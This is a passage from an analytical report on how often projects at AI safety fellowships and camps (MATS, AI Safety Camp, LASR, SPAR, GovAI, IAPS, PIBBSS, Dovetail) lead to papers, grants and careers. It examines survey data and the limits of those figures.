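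The 46% response rate implies about 157 alumni, of whom 49 said they had published. The true publication rate could therefore be anywhere from 31%, if none of the non-respondents had published, to 85%, if all of them had. Respondents had also had between about half a year and more than two years to publish. MATS did not report separate rates for alumni with and without an extension, and many of its extensions at that time were shorter and depended on outside grants.

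In the survey, 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. Ten percent thought MATS had brought publication forward by more than six months, and 14% by one to six months. Only 8% thought it had made the publication much better. These answers are about the whole programme rather than the extension, and "possibly" can express a lot of doubt, but they suggest that alumni see the main benefit as getting the work done at all.

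A survey from the third quarter of 2025 allows a comparison between fellows with and without an extension. It had 123 respondents, and MATS could match 106 of them to a cohort. Among respondents from cohorts five to eight, 35 of the 54 who had an extension reported a publication (65%), as did 26 of the 42 who had none (62%). These counts are calculated from the published percentages. The gap is 3 points, compared with 15 points in the tracker.

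That result is weaker evidence against extensions than it seems, because the eighth cohort's extension had barely begun when MATS ran the survey and could hardly have helped its fellows yet. Without that cohort, the rates are 81% (29 of 36) and 74% (20 of 27). With so few people, the data are compatible with a gap of almost 30 points or with no gap.

The survey is also opt-in, and MATS warns that it attracts engaged and successful alumni. This bias may be stronger among people who left after the main phase, because someone who spent three months at MATS, went back to an unrelated job and never published has little reason to fill in a form two years later.

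Among eighth-cohort fellows who replied to the survey, 33% (6 of 18) of those who went on to an extension reported a publication, compared with 40% (6 of 15) of the others. By May 2026, the tracker listed 63% of the extended group as published and 48% of the rest. If an extension helps fellows publish, the extended group should pull ahead like this after the main phase. But the evidence is thin because it rests on 33 survey replies and compares self-reports with a list of papers.

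More than a third of these 33 respondents already had a publication, which is also odd because their main phase had ended in late August and the survey quarter ended in September. Very few projects go from a closing poster to a paper in five weeks. Some respondents may have counted forum posts or papers from work outside MATS.

The same survey casts doubt on the claim in MATS's job advertisement that extended fellows typically have a paper at a major conference. In the fifth to seventh cohorts, 15 of the 36 respondents who did extensions (42%) reported a paper at a top conference, as did 11 of the 27 who did not (41%). The share among all extended fellows in those cohorts was probably lower, because successful alumni are more likely to reply. Most extensions in the survey lasted about four months, so the claim may still be right for fellows with extensions of six to twelve months.

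### Programmes that schedule the paper

LASR Labs builds its 13-week programme around one paper per team, and its project plan has no extension phase.

LASR Labs plans its timetable backwards from the finished paper. In the first week, participants examine a handful of projects with help from staff, learn to judge which are worth doing and state their preferences. LASR Labs then assigns them to teams, which have the remaining 12 weeks for research and writing. A MATS fellow may spend several early weeks on ideas they later drop, but a LASR participant has much less room to do so because the candidate projects already exist when they arrive.

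Working in teams makes LASR's 12-week schedule more realistic than it sounds. Three or four people working 40 hours a week for 12 weeks put in 1,440 to 1,920 hours, while a MATS fellow working alone reaches about 1,520 hours only at the end of a six-month extension. A LASR paper can therefore have as much work behind it as an extended MATS project, in a third of the time. But a team still has to wait for long training runs to end, and four people can't explore one uncertain idea after another in 12 weeks as easily as one person can in nine months.

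LASR's results suggest that the approach works. LASR Labs says all five of its 2024 papers were accepted at NeurIPS workshops. In 2025, LASR teams had three papers accepted at the main NeurIPS conference, one of them as a talk, and another paper won a best paper award at an ICML workshop. NeurIPS and ICML are both leading machine learning conferences.

Workshops are smaller events held alongside a conference, and it is generally easier to get a paper into one than into the conference itself. Five out of five is still a better record than any MATS cohort's, and LASR achieved it without extensions. But the figures are hard to compare, because LASR counts papers and MATS counts people. LASR's "all 5 papers" would also leave out any 2024 team that failed to write one. The 2025 results are highlights chosen for an advertisement, and LASR doesn't mention how many teams it had that year, so it is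 hard to judge how impressive three conference papers are.

Submission is also a lower bar than acceptance. LASR counts a preprint as a submitted paper, so a team can meet the programme's goal without any reviewer reading its work. This report also counts a project with a preprint as completed. A team that wants to get its preprint into a conference has to find time after the programme ends, when its members may have started other jobs.

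## What happens to team projects from part-time and remote programmes

A LASR team has 12 full-time weeks to produce its paper. An AI Safety Camp team has about as many weeks, but its members commit to only ten hours a week, and nobody pays them to continue afterwards. The camp lets people take part from their own time zone, alongside a degree or a job, so that they can find out whether AI safety research suits them. Members therefore have to fit the project around their other commitments, especially once the camp is over.

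A participant who sets aside ten hours a week for a project can easily lose that time. AI Safety Camp used to let people join more than one team, but those who did usually ran out of time and dropped out of one of the projects. It now lets each participant commit to only one team, though they can still help others.

AI Safety Camp's stipends were also modest, set at $1,500 for a project lead and $1,000 for a team member. For the 10th edition, it had enough money for leads and for members in low-income countries, but not for other members.

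When the camp ends, a team also loses its deadline and often its weekly meeting. Chris Leong, who led a team in the 10th edition, wrote that the meetings had kept him accountable and that he several times finished work he would otherwise have put off.

AI Safety Camp tries to prevent teams from gradually abandoning their projects. In its planning template, it tells project leads that projects "have a beginning and an end" and asks what the team will have produced by the end. Leads also have to describe a backup plan and the least ambitious version of the project, which may be all that a team of four people with jobs can finish.

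### The 10th edition, project by project

The 10th edition of AI Safety Camp received 405 applications for 32 projects. AI Safety Camp (2025) describes 27 of them in its list of outputs. The other five may have failed to form a team, merged with another project or stopped early. A few projects in the 9th edition never reached the closing presentations, according to AI Safety Camp.

The table sorts the 27 projects by the most finished output listed for each. The last two rows overlap with the others.

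| What the project lists | Projects | Share of 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Paper or preprint | 4 | 15% |
| Post, report, website, tool or code | 13 | 48% |
| Document of unclear type | 4 | 15% |
| Only a talk, slides, poster or sign-up form | 5 | 19% |
| Only a summary | 1 | 4% |
| *Also:* an award for further work | 1 | 4% |
| *Also:* research still under way or planned | 6 | 22% |

In one of the four papers, the team measured how closely language models follow Bayes' theorem, the rule for how much new evidence should change a belief. Larger and more capable models followed it more closely. Another team found that GPT-2, an early language model, relies heavily on punctuation marks in its internal processing, while Google's Gemma does not.

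The third paper is about Abram Demski's research agenda. He gave his team weekly lectures on it, and the four members helped him revise the paper. Two of them became co-authors. The fourth paper is a survey of representation engineering, a way of finding and editing concepts such as honesty inside a model. It came from a project called *Evaluating LLM Safety in a Multilingual World*, so the team seems to have changed topic.

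Thirteen projects list an output less formal than a paper. One team wrote a series of forum posts on whether to think of language models as simulators or as agents. Another built a framework that automates attacks on a model over several turns of conversation, and found that these were more effective than single-message attacks. A team working on automated research wrote a template that is now part of the official code of AI Scientist, a system made by the company Sakana. Two campaigning teams published a website about controlling the computing power behind AI and a set of analyses of other social movements.

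Some of the thirteen outputs cover only part of the work. A ten-person team studying how models represent concepts split into an American and a European group. The Americans mostly ran individual projects and met weekly to discuss them. The only written output listed is a summary of one member's project. A team that studied whether AI systems should have rights lists a tool for tracking the literature, but no report of its argument. The 23-person team and the team working on deception list interim reports.

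Three more projects list a website, a set of prototypes and an "output document". Another four list items that are hard to classify from their titles, such as "Work-out".

Good results didn't always lead to a write-up. One team studied soft optimisation, which means limiting how hard an AI system pursues an imperfect goal. Its methods beat the standard approach in both test settings, but it lists only a short talk. Another team, which found that leading language models can form and test scientific hypotheses but not reliably, lists slides. A team comparing brain signals with a model's internal activity found small correlations that needed more experiments, and it also lists only a talk. The other two projects in this row list a poster and a form for people interested in a course on AI liability.

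The project with only a summary was a street campaign in San Francisco. Its members handed out leaflets several days a week for three months, so there was little to publish.

About ten of the 27 projects (37%) clearly left results that others can use. These are the four papers, the posts on simulators, the attack framework, the Sakana template, the two campaigning outputs and a study of planning in language models. A generous count gives 19 (70%), leaving out only the two interim reports and the projects in the talk and summary rows.

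Six teams described ongoing or planned research. The most ambitious, a team trying to build a "virtuous" AI system, intended to finish a dataset, retrain a model on it and publish at least three papers. Only one team reported an award for further work, which was computing time rather than money.

The publication rate is similar if we count people instead of projects. If every member of the other three teams is an author, the four papers have 19 authors from the camp, including Demski and his two co-authors. That is about 11% of the 174 places on the 27 teams. The rate for MATS's ninth cohort was close to this, at 14%, though some of those fellows had probably published work from outside the fellowship.

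### Projects that finish later

The organisers published the list four months after the camp, but some projects from earlier editions led to papers later than that. Four participants in the first camp, in early 2018, began a paper on a problem in reinforcement learning, the training of AI systems through rewards. They published it in December 2020, and NeurIPS accepted it the following year. A team at the 2023 camp studied how small neural networks solve mazes and posted its preprint that December.

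Plans to publish are a poor guide to what teams will publish, because some are delayed and others are abandoned. At the end of the 2023 camp, AI Safety Camp (2023) announced that one member of a team studying human values would publish a literature overview in July. LessWrong lists the post as published on 30 August. Five teams from the 9th edition reported only that a write-up was coming. Some of these write-ups may have appeared, but a list can still mention a draft years after the team has stopped working on it.

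One team from the 4th camp, in 2020, did stay together. Adam Shimi, Joe Collman, Michele Campolo and Sabrina Tang studied goal-directedness, or what it means for a system to pursue a goal. They wrote a series of forum posts, the last five of which came out after the camp. Shimi, Collman and Campolo then published a second series together.

The camp may not deserve much credit for this. Shimi was already working on goal-directedness before he applied, and Ellen thought he would probably have written about as much without the camp. His earlier commitment may also explain why the team lasted, since a project depends less on the programme's schedule when its leader would work on it anyway.

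People continue to develop some ideas in later editions of the camp. Roland Pihlakas was on a team in the 5th edition that worked on AI systems with several goals at once. The work continued over the next two editions and led to a journal article. In the 10th edition, he led a new team on AI agents that have to balance several human values.

Perhaps more often, people return to a programme without their earlier project. Manuela García Toro worked on the growth of the PauseAI movement in the 10th edition of AI Safety Camp. For the 11th, the camp lists her as the lead of a project on the psychological risks of chatbots.

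### Grants after the camp

AI Safety Camp reports that projects begun at the camp had received $1.4 million in grants by early 2025. The individual grants went to 11 projects from the first nine editions and add up to $1,378,000.

| Project | Edition | Later grants |
|---|---|---|
| Policy proposals for high-risk AI | 8 | $594,000 |
| AGI inherent non-safety | 7 | $305,000 |
| Modelling cooperation | 3 | $240,000 |
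| Modularity | 6 | $125,000 |
| Seven other projects | 1, 4, 5, 6, 9 | $114,000 |

The policy project received 43% of the money, and the top four projects together received 92%. The median project received $30,000, enough to pay one person for a few months. The Survival and Flourishing Fund provided more than half of the total.

Most AI Safety Camp projects received no later grants. The camp counted 74 teams in its first eight editions, and nine of them (12%) are among the 11 projects that later received grants.

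Ellen, one of the programme's organisers, leads the project with the second-largest total, which received 22% of the money. The project studies whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, could ever be controlled. The organisers are open about his dual role. Ellen can bring the project back to the camp and recruit new people, as he did in the 10th edition, while an ordinary team has to keep its members together or find new ones itself.

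The true total may be higher. Lucius Bushnaq, who worked on the modularity project, said it received further grants after the $125,000. He also said the research continued for two years, first on grants and then at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation.

A grant shows that a funder wanted the work to continue, not that the team finished it. The team may also have done more work between the camp and the grant. At the end of the 8th camp, the policy team had planned a second phase until the end of 2023, was open to new collaborators and was drafting text for European AI standards. Ariel Gil, a team member, argued that the camp suits projects that would not yet qualify for funding, because volunteers can produce the first results. If he is right, few projects are funded partly because few teams qualify within three months.

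### Arb Research's assessment

The organisers commissioned an assessment of the camp from Arb Research, which had ties to the camp. They count Arb among the organisations that grew out of conversations there, and the assessment uses Arb's co-founder, Gavin Leech, as an example of a typical researcher the camp produced. Ellen explained that Leech had stepped back and put Sam Holton, who had no connection with the camp, in charge. Holton's co-author, Misha Yagudin, had taken part in early editions. Ellen advised readers to treat the results with caution.

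Holton and Yagudin surveyed participants from all the camps, and about 10% of them (24 people) responded. People with strong opinions are more likely to answer a survey, so the evaluators also traced 101 participants from the 4th to 6th camps. They chose these camps because all three were virtual and enough time had passed for later work to appear.

Of the 101 people, 21 first published on AI or AI safety after the camp. The evaluators excluded those with earlier research experience in AI or a related field, which left eight people (8%) who had plausibly changed career because of the camp. In the survey, four of the 24 respondents (17%) called the camp pivotal to their move into alignment research. If none of the non-respondents changed direction, the four would be 1.6% of all participants.

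From these figures, Arb Research estimated with 70% confidence that 5 to 10% of participants become AI safety researchers who would not otherwise have done so. The estimate is based on only eight people out of 101, so even if the evaluators judged all eight careers correctly, the true rate could plausibly be about 4 to 15% through chance alone. The evaluators also had no comparison group, such as applicants who just missed a place, who might have entered the field at a similar rate.

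The evaluators estimated the cost of each new researcher at roughly $12,000 to $30,000. Their estimates ranged from $6,000 under their most optimistic assumptions to $60,000 under their most pessimistic.

The assessment measures participants' careers, so we can learn little from it about the projects. Holton and Yagudin deliberately excluded the camp project, and any work that followed from it, when they looked for new publications. The 21 therefore leave out a participant whose team wrote an excellent paper but who published nothing else, while including one whose project failed but who later published on a different topic.

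Projects may help participants with later applications even if they never become papers. Of the 20 people who answered the survey question about this, 14 had mentioned their camp project in later applications, and two of them considered it crucial to getting grants or safety-related jobs.

Arb Research did not try to judge the quality of the research because it considered this too difficult. It also couldn't measure whether the camp made people work harder or more productively, or helped them choose better projects. It suggested that someone assess research quality directly and find out why some participants never moved into AI safety.

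### The dispute over papers

Before the camp's 10th edition, a critic on an online forum reviewed the papers that the organisers had listed in a fundraising appeal. The critic wanted to know how good the camp was now that it had competitors such as MATS. All but two of the papers dated from 2021 or earlier. One of the two was in what the critic called a second-tier journal, and the other was at a NeurIPS workshop. The critic found no recent paper at a top conference.

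The critic's count is a little harsh. A team from the 5th camp began *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a paper on AI systems that keep their skills in a new setting but pursue the wrong goal. It appeared in the proceedings of ICML 2022, but the critic presumably dated it by an earlier version. Even with this strong paper, the record for those years looks thin.

Ellen replied that the organisers don't try to get participants into selective journals or conferences. The camp exists to let people on the edge of the field learn by doing, so he saw the papers as a by-product. He also argued that much of the most valued AI safety research did not first appear in peer-reviewed venues, and asked the critic to consider forum posts too. He said past camps had produced about 50 research outputs.

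The critic answered that peer review is a basic check that work is new, clearly explained and above some minimum standard, and that conferences give newcomers a chance to meet experienced researchers. The critic's example of a forum post was one by the soft optimisation team of the 8th camp. The critic estimated that the team had spent 24 person-weeks on it, and judged it slightly weaker than a post the critic had written alone in nine weeks.

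A member of the team thought 12 to 15 person-weeks was closer, since they had worked about ten hours a week. That fits the format, as five people working ten hours a week for 12 weeks work 600 hours, or 15 full-time weeks. They were also beginners and spent much of the time learning the subject. A part-time team produces less research than one experienced person would in the same number of hours, but for a training programme the learning is part of the result.

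Ellen did accept papers as a check, writing that he would be concerned if the relative number of papers, grants and jobs fell in later editions. There's no clear sign of a fall in papers. The organisers know of papers from eight of the 74 teams in the first eight editions (11%), and from at least two of the 29 projects offered in the 9th (7%), including a method for making a model harder to retrain for harmful purposes. The 10th edition has four from 27 (15%). These numbers are small and probably incomplete, and the newest teams have had the least time to publish. Still, the camp's paper record seems to have been thin from the start, rather than getting worse when other programmes arrived.

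The dispute is also about which projects the camp should accept. An evaluator for two funders had guessed that most of the 9th edition's projects would not interest him much. Linda Linsefors, who ran the camp with Ellen at the time, was not surprised. AI Safety Camp accepts every project that meets a minimum standard instead of making them compete, and she expected people to disagree about which ones were useless. She argued that for many participants, a mediocre project is still better than studying alone. Leong, who was grateful for the programme, wanted the organisers to be stricter, because newcomers can't easily tell which projects are worth their time.

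### SPAR and Apart Research

SPAR tells applicants on its website that "most projects lead to published papers or preprints with mentee co-authors". If this is true, SPAR projects lead to papers far more often than AI Safety Camp projects do, even though SPAR mentees may work as little as five hours a week.

SPAR's claim could be true. The projects are the mentors' own ideas, and a mentor who needs the paper has a reason to finish it after the mentees leave. The claim also includes preprints. But SPAR gives only a selection of successful projects, with no count, and doesn't say which rounds the claim covers or how long after a round a paper can appear and still qualify.

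SPAR's demo day on 11 May 2025 featured more than 40 projects, and the one on 13 December featured more than 90, according to SPAR. For most projects at each event to reach a preprint, the two rounds would have to produce at least 67 papers. Kairos has reported only 80 projects for the autumn round, so the number of projects depends on the source and when they were counted.

In its invitation to the May event, SPAR (2025) said that projects from that spring had already won places at conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML. NeurIPS collects papers in May and announces its decisions in the autumn, so a project that began that spring could not have had a place there by 11 May. The sentence probably refers to projects from earlier rounds, as the December invitation does.

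SPAR also tells applicants that many mentors and mentees keep working together after the programme, "leading to publications and career opportunities". This suggests that a good share of its papers depend on optional, unpaid work after the programme ends, and that a demo-day poster is often an early version of the work. Some of the 90 teams in December will have carried on, and others will have lost their mentees to exams or jobs. A list of every project in one round, with links to any resulting papers, would be enough to test the claim.

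SPAR's claim is at least about projects rather than mentees, which matters because its teams can be large. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, led three SPAR projects with 15 mentees in total, according to its *Summer Update 2026* (2026).

Apart Research holds weekend hackathons, after which some teams join a longer fellowship to develop their project further. A publication rate for the fellowship alone would leave out all the projects that ended with the weekend. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 teams enter a hackathon, ten continue to the fellowship and six of those publish. The fellowship's publication rate is 60%, but the rate for all the projects that began at the hackathon is 6%. Only the 6% rate is comparable with that of a programme that counts every team from its first day.

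## What happens to governance and theory projects

A machine learning conference paper is a less suitable goal for governance and theory projects than for teams that run experiments on language models. Governance researchers often write for a few officials who need advice by a certain date, and theorists may need longer than one programme to get any result. A publication rate based on conference papers would make many of these projects look like failures.

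### Policy work that ends outside conferences

GovAI tells applicants to its *Winter Fellowship 2026* that their research could become a report, white paper, journal article, op-ed or blog post. Its research managers help fellows decide which output would be most valuable.

GovAI's own researchers publish in a similar mix of formats. GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) lists 49 different outputs: 29 papers, reports and book chapters, 9 short analyses, 6 opinion articles and 5 pieces of policy advice. (GovAI puts its total at over 60, so the list may be a selection.) Some of the papers appeared in *Science* and at ICML, so governance research can pass peer review. But counting only the 29 more formal works would miss 41% of the list.

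At least four of the five pieces of policy advice respond to requests for comment from US agencies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). An agency publishes a draft, collects comments until a closing date and then revises the text. A fellow who spends an extra month polishing a response for a conference may miss the closing date, and the response is then of little use to the agency.

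Other advice never becomes public. In 2025, GovAI researchers gave AI companies feedback on their safety frameworks, the policies that set out how a company will keep its models' risks acceptable. They also gave expert opinions on the scope of the EU's AI Act through a European Commission research centre. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) does not list policy advice as a separate category of output, so a reader relying on that list would miss this work.

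The definition of a completed project requires public results, so a fellow whose main product is a private briefing has an unfinished project, even if officials follow every recommendation in it. If private work counted, outsiders would have to rely on the fellow's own account of it.

Public responses are easier to check, but they show only that someone finished the work. A reader can compare an agency's draft with its final version and look for changes that match the advice. Even then, it's hard to know whose advice led to a change. In 2024, for example, GovAI researchers commented on a NIST draft about the misuse of powerful AI models, and a fellow at another organisation wrote recommendations on the same document.

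### The first IAPS fellows

That fellow, Christopher Covino, was at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), which ran its first three-month fellowship in 2024. IAPS published short accounts of what each of its twelve fellows worked on and did next. None of the accounts includes a conference paper.

Covino also wrote recommendations for an AI safety board at the US Department of Homeland Security and for a bill called the Secure AI Act. He published an article on how the AI industry could regulate itself, using the electricity industry as a model. Tao Burga co-wrote a paper with the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, on what US chip companies could gain from building governance mechanisms into their chips. He also reviewed the literature that compares AI with nuclear technology.

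Three fellows worked with The Future Society, a policy organisation. Tereza Zoumpalova led a public consultation of civil society before the Paris AI Action Summit. Amin Oueslati led the organisation's contribution on risk assessment and mitigation to the EU's Code of Practice, which explains how companies can meet their duties under the AI Act. Jonathan Schmidt analysed drafts of the same code. The drafting continued after the twelve-week fellowship, and Oueslati and Schmidt stayed with The Future Society and kept working on the code.

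For the remaining seven fellows, IAPS describes the research but doesn't name a publication or a government process that it contributed to. One fellow classified the safeguards for AI agents, and another mapped measures that countries might agree on to make AI development more predictable. Two fellows studied how countries could detect violations of an AI treaty.

The completion rate for this cohort is zero by the conference test, and 42% (five of twelve fellows) if we count a named publication or a direct contribution to a policy process. The true rate may be higher, since some of the other seven may have published later or published something that IAPS left out. The 42% also doesn't measure influence, because a consultation response that nobody read counts the same as one that changed the policy text.

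IAPS has since separated these two types of work. Its *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027* offers a research track, in which fellows aim for something publishable, and an applied track of hands-on policy work that need not lead to a single output. GovAI's Applied Track, piloted in summer 2026, is also for projects other than traditional research. A publication rate makes sense only for the research tracks, so programmes that run both would have to report the two tracks separately.

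### One GovAI project from fellowship to paper

GovAI hosted 36 seasonal fellows in 2024 and 81 in 2025, although the director's note in the 2025 report gives 74. It publishes a post for each cohort, such as *Winter Fellowship 2024 Wrap Up* and *Summer Fellowship 2024 Wrap Up*, describing what fellows worked on during the three months. GovAI's annual reports list its outputs without marking which ones began as fellowship projects, so a reader has to search for each fellow's later publications to find out what happened to the projects afterwards.

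Jamie Bernardi, a fellow in GovAI's winter 2024 cohort, co-wrote a paper on societal adaptation to advanced AI during his fellowship (*Jamie Bernardi*, a profile by IAPS, where he was also a 2024 fellow). Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) posted the paper as a preprint in May 2024. GovAI announced the end of its previous winter fellowship in mid-May 2023, so if the 2024 dates were similar, the paper came out within weeks of the programme ending.

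The paper starts from the problem that controlling which AI systems exist gets harder as more developers become able to build them. Bernardi and his co-authors argue that society should also adapt, as it does to climate change, by finding ways to avoid, defend against and remedy harmful uses of AI. They apply the idea to election interference, cyberterrorism and the loss of control over AI systems. The argument is conceptual and needed no experiments, which may help explain why the preprint appeared so quickly.

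The paper has five authors, including GovAI's director of policy and research, and the first three contributed equally. The annual report lists it alongside papers by permanent staff and does not indicate that at least one author was a fellow.

Bernardi continued working on the subject in a second fellowship, at IAPS, later in 2024. He planned to develop proposals that governments could use to help society adapt. By the end of the fellowship he had narrowed this to cyber defence, and had worked on agreements that would give defence agencies early access to new AI models. A count of GovAI's completed projects would include the paper but not this later work.

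The projects of the other 35 fellows from 2024 have not been traced, so a publication rate can't be calculated. Bernardi's project is unlikely to be typical, because he had already co-founded an organisation that runs courses on AI safety and governance, and because a project that led to a well-known group's paper is easier to find than one that ended as an internal memo.

Even a full list of publications would be hard to interpret, because fellows start from different points. GovAI notes in its posts on both 2024 cohorts and the winter and summer 2025 cohorts that some fellows entered a field new to them while others extended their previous work. A paper published a month after the programme may therefore rest on a year of earlier research. A programme could raise its publication rate by admitting more people who arrive with a half-finished project.

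GovAI built its first comprehensive database of alumni careers in 2025 and plans to use it to improve selection and career support. The database tracks people rather than projects, but adding a link to whatever came out of each fellow's project would take little extra work.

GovAI's closest equivalent to an extension is its Research Scholar programme, which offers one-year visiting positions. It supported 15 scholars in 2025. Even if all of them had come from that year's seasonal fellowship, only 19% of the fellows would have had a place. Scholars don't have to continue an earlier project, and some spend part of the year on loan to a government department or the OECD.

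### PIBBSS and its twelve projects

PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) recruits researchers from fields that study intelligence in nature and pairs them with AI safety mentors. Its fellows typically have a doctorate or are working on one. In 2024 they spent June to September in the shared London office that many MATS fellows use during their extension.

PIBBSS's retrospective on that summer lists all twelve projects, with links to any available output. The table sorts them by each project's most finished output.

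| Most finished output | Projects |
|---|---|
| Full paper | 1 |
| Extended abstract accepted at a conference | 1 |
| Forum post | 2 |
| Published work in progress | 1 |
| Project website | 1 |
| Recorded presentation only | 5 |
| Background research for later journalism | 1 |

Four of the twelve (33%) had produced a paper, an abstract or a forum post within months of the programme. That share should rise with time, since Matthew Clarke was preparing his results for publication and PIBBSS reports that several projects were heading for a journal or conference. Clarke had studied sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into separate features, and found that the features appear together in patterns that would be unexpected if they were independent, as is commonly assumed.

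The five projects with only a presentation include both theory and experiments. Yevgeny Liokumovich, an assistant professor of mathematics, worked out additional terms in a formula from singular learning theory, which describes how models such as neural networks learn. Baram Sosis tested ways of measuring what a language model believes while it reasons step by step. Liokumovich planned to continue working with researchers in the area, so a talk at the end of the summer may have been a reasonable place to pause.

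Six of the eight mentors who answered rated the outcomes at 7 out of 10 or higher, and one described a fellow's work as "a 70th percentile paper in mech interp" (mechanistic interpretability). Eight of nine said they were at least somewhat likely to want to mentor again. The mentors were judging projects they had helped to choose and supervise, and PIBBSS doesn't define what counts as an outcome. As with the mentor ratings at MATS, a high score may reflect the fellow's progress more than the project's.

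PIBBSS may well be happy with that. Its *Retrospective* on the previous year's fellowship calls the programme "centrally a talent intervention", and its 2024 highlights begin with career changes.

PIBBSS describes the lack of structured support after its fellowship as a weakness and planned to strengthen that support in 2025. It had also cut the closing retreat to save money, and concluded that a clear ending to the programme mattered more than it had expected. A fellow with a half-finished proof leaves with a mentor's contact details and perhaps a good idea of the next step, but without the funding that comes with a MATS extension.

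PIBBSS had launched an affiliate programme to support sustained research in January 2024, five months before the summer fellows arrived. It doesn't present the programme as an extension of the fellowship, and it names no one from the 2024 cohort who became an affiliate. Some fellows continued their work elsewhere, through universities or research organisations. PIBBSS was also considering a new funding model that would support particular research directions. This might suit theory better than grants for single cohorts, since support could continue after the summer.

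### Three months of agent foundations

Magdalena Wache's project was the most finished in the PIBBSS cohort and one of the most mathematical. It produced a full paper on factored space models, a way of describing cause and effect when the same system can be viewed at different levels of detail. Within months, fellows at another programme were reading the new paper on these models together.

That programme belonged to Dovetail, a small group that works on agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means for a system to pursue goals. Its organiser had a $60,000 grant from the Long-Term Future Fund and offered fellows $25 an hour. The organiser accepted three of the 14 applicants, and a former member of the organiser's AI Safety Camp team joined them.

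At the camp, the team had spent most of its three months learning the basics of AI safety and agent foundations. The organiser hoped that paid fellows with a stronger interest in the subject would get further, but essentially the same thing happened. The organiser concluded that new people need about three months to get up to speed.

The four fellows wrote eight forum posts. Four explain existing ideas, two contain small original results and two give opinions on the research agenda. The organiser encouraged the explanatory posts because writing one exposes gaps in the writer's understanding and good explanations of this research are rare. The fellows wrote no papers, and the organiser thought that papers based on this material would have been possible but a waste of readers' time.

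Governance and theory projects are difficult to classify by public output. A finished forum post counts as completion, so a fellow who clearly explains a known theorem has completed a project, even if they made no progress on the question it was supposed to answer. The test is too generous in that case, but it is too strict for policy briefings that are kept private.

The organiser says the papers are missing because experiments fit into three months and agent foundations work does not. A team can train a small model, test a hypothesis and write a coherent paper even if the result is surprising, but a proof that fails halfway usually leaves much less to publish. The organiser allowed one exception, for projects whose leader has already done enough research to hand out smaller pieces of it. The AI Safety Camp paper on Abram Demski's agenda fits this exception, since he had the ideas before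 his team began. Wache's paper may fit it too, because PIBBSS praises her for making complex concepts accessible, which suggests that she was developing an existing framework.

Other causes probably contributed at Dovetail. The four fellows worked fewer hours than planned. By mid-February they had been paid about $24,000, which comes to 960 hours, or 240 each, half of what a MATS fellow works in a 12-week main phase. Each fellow also chose a different project, so they collaborated less, and the organiser struggled to follow the technical details of all four. The organiser thought some of them would have been just as happy on a shared project. The organiser also took part of the blame for the lack of results, and admitted to having produced none in three years of research.

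Dovetail's fellows had worked less than the budget covered, so there was money left to continue for another three or four months. The organiser kept the same four people instead of recruiting a new group, which would have had to start by learning the basics. All four could stay, whereas MATS fellows have to apply for their extension.

Before the extra months began, the organiser expected a much better chance of results in the second period. What those months produced has not been traced. Spending the whole remaining grant on pay would have funded 360 more hours for each fellow, for a total of 600 hours, or 15 full-time weeks. The organiser estimated that fellows had spent most of the first six weeks learning the basics.

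## Projects that continue in jobs, doctorates and new organisations

Dovetail's four fellows could carry on because the programme had money left over. Most fellows have to find a new position when their funding ends, and the project's future then depends on whether that position allows them to work on it.

A project does not necessarily continue when the fellow finds a job in AI safety. One MATS alumnus credited a job in AI alignment to the workshop paper and skills that came out of the programme, but did not mention doing any more work on the paper. Employers usually have their own research plans, so a new recruit may have to drop the old project when they start.

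In the same survey, which covered the first four MATS cohorts, 54% of respondents had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews. 49% said MATS had helped them in hiring by improving their skills, and 38% said it had helped by giving them credentials that employers could recognise. A fellow can gain skills and credentials even from a project that ends with the fellowship.

### What the spring 2024 fellows did next

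The most detailed career figures come from MATS, which followed up with 18 of the 36 fellows in its spring 2024 extension, MATS 5.1, about five months after it ended. Six (33%) were doing independent research, which means working without an employer, usually on grants. Four (22%) were doing a doctorate, and three (17%) had no paid position. One was building skills in industry, outside AI safety, and one had co-founded a research organisation.

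The summary of the MATS retrospective puts the share of fellows who worked at AI safety organisations at 6% (one person), but the body puts it at about 17% (three people). The larger figure is more plausible because it brings the total to exactly 18, while the smaller one leaves it two short. The summary's figure is for "technical" safety organisations, so the other two fellows may have had policy or other non-technical jobs.

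Most fellows had wanted to work at a frontier lab, a company that builds the most capable AI models. MATS found no clear case of a fellow who planned to join one and did. One fellow took a technical job at a frontier lab, but not in safety, and at least one who had wanted a lab job was unemployed. Plans for a doctorate succeeded more often, as two fellows started or continued one as their first choice.

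Mentors thought that 41% of the cohort these fellows came from could get a job offer from an AI safety team and that 16% could found a new organisation within a year (MATS). If the larger figure above is right, 17% of the fellows in the follow-up had a job at a safety organisation and 6% had founded one. The mentors were judging ability rather than predicting careers, and some fellows preferred a doctorate. But the fellows in the extension had passed a second selection, so they should have done at least as well as the whole cohort. MATS attributes the unemployment partly to a shortage of positions and partly to its own failure to prepare fellows for leaving.

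Five months is also a short follow-up period for career outcomes. MATS quotes a 5.1 fellow named Sara Price in the retrospective, and by January 2026 Anthropic listed a Sara Price as a possible mentor for its own fellowship. If they are the same person, at least one fellow from this group reached a frontier lab.

The six independent researchers had the best chance of continuing their projects because they could choose what to work on. MATS doesn't say how many continued.

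### Grants for independent research

Independent researchers need money, so funding figures could show how many fellows were able to carry on. MATS asked about funding in its alumni survey from the third quarter of 2025. The figures below give the answers of the 106 respondents with a known cohort, converted from percentages to numbers of people.

| Cohort | Respondents | Received funding after MATS | Share |
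|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 | 20 | 18 | 90% |
| 6 | 23 | 15 | 65% |
| 7 | 30 | 9 | 30% |
| 8 | 33 | 7 | 21% |

Part of this apparent collapse in funding probably comes from a change in how extensions were funded. Fellows in the fifth cohort needed outside funding to get an extension, and all four respondents from that extension reported some. MATS later began to arrange the money itself, so a fellow in the seventh cohort could have spent months continuing a project on a MATS stipend and still have answered that they had received no funding after MATS. Older cohorts have also had more time to apply for grants.

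MATS advises reading the survey's results as an upper bound because the survey is opt-in. The funding figures are not necessarily an upper bound, though, because MATS treated blank answers as "no funding", which lowers the figures. The survey also doesn't show whether a grant paid for the fellowship project, a different project or a new organisation.

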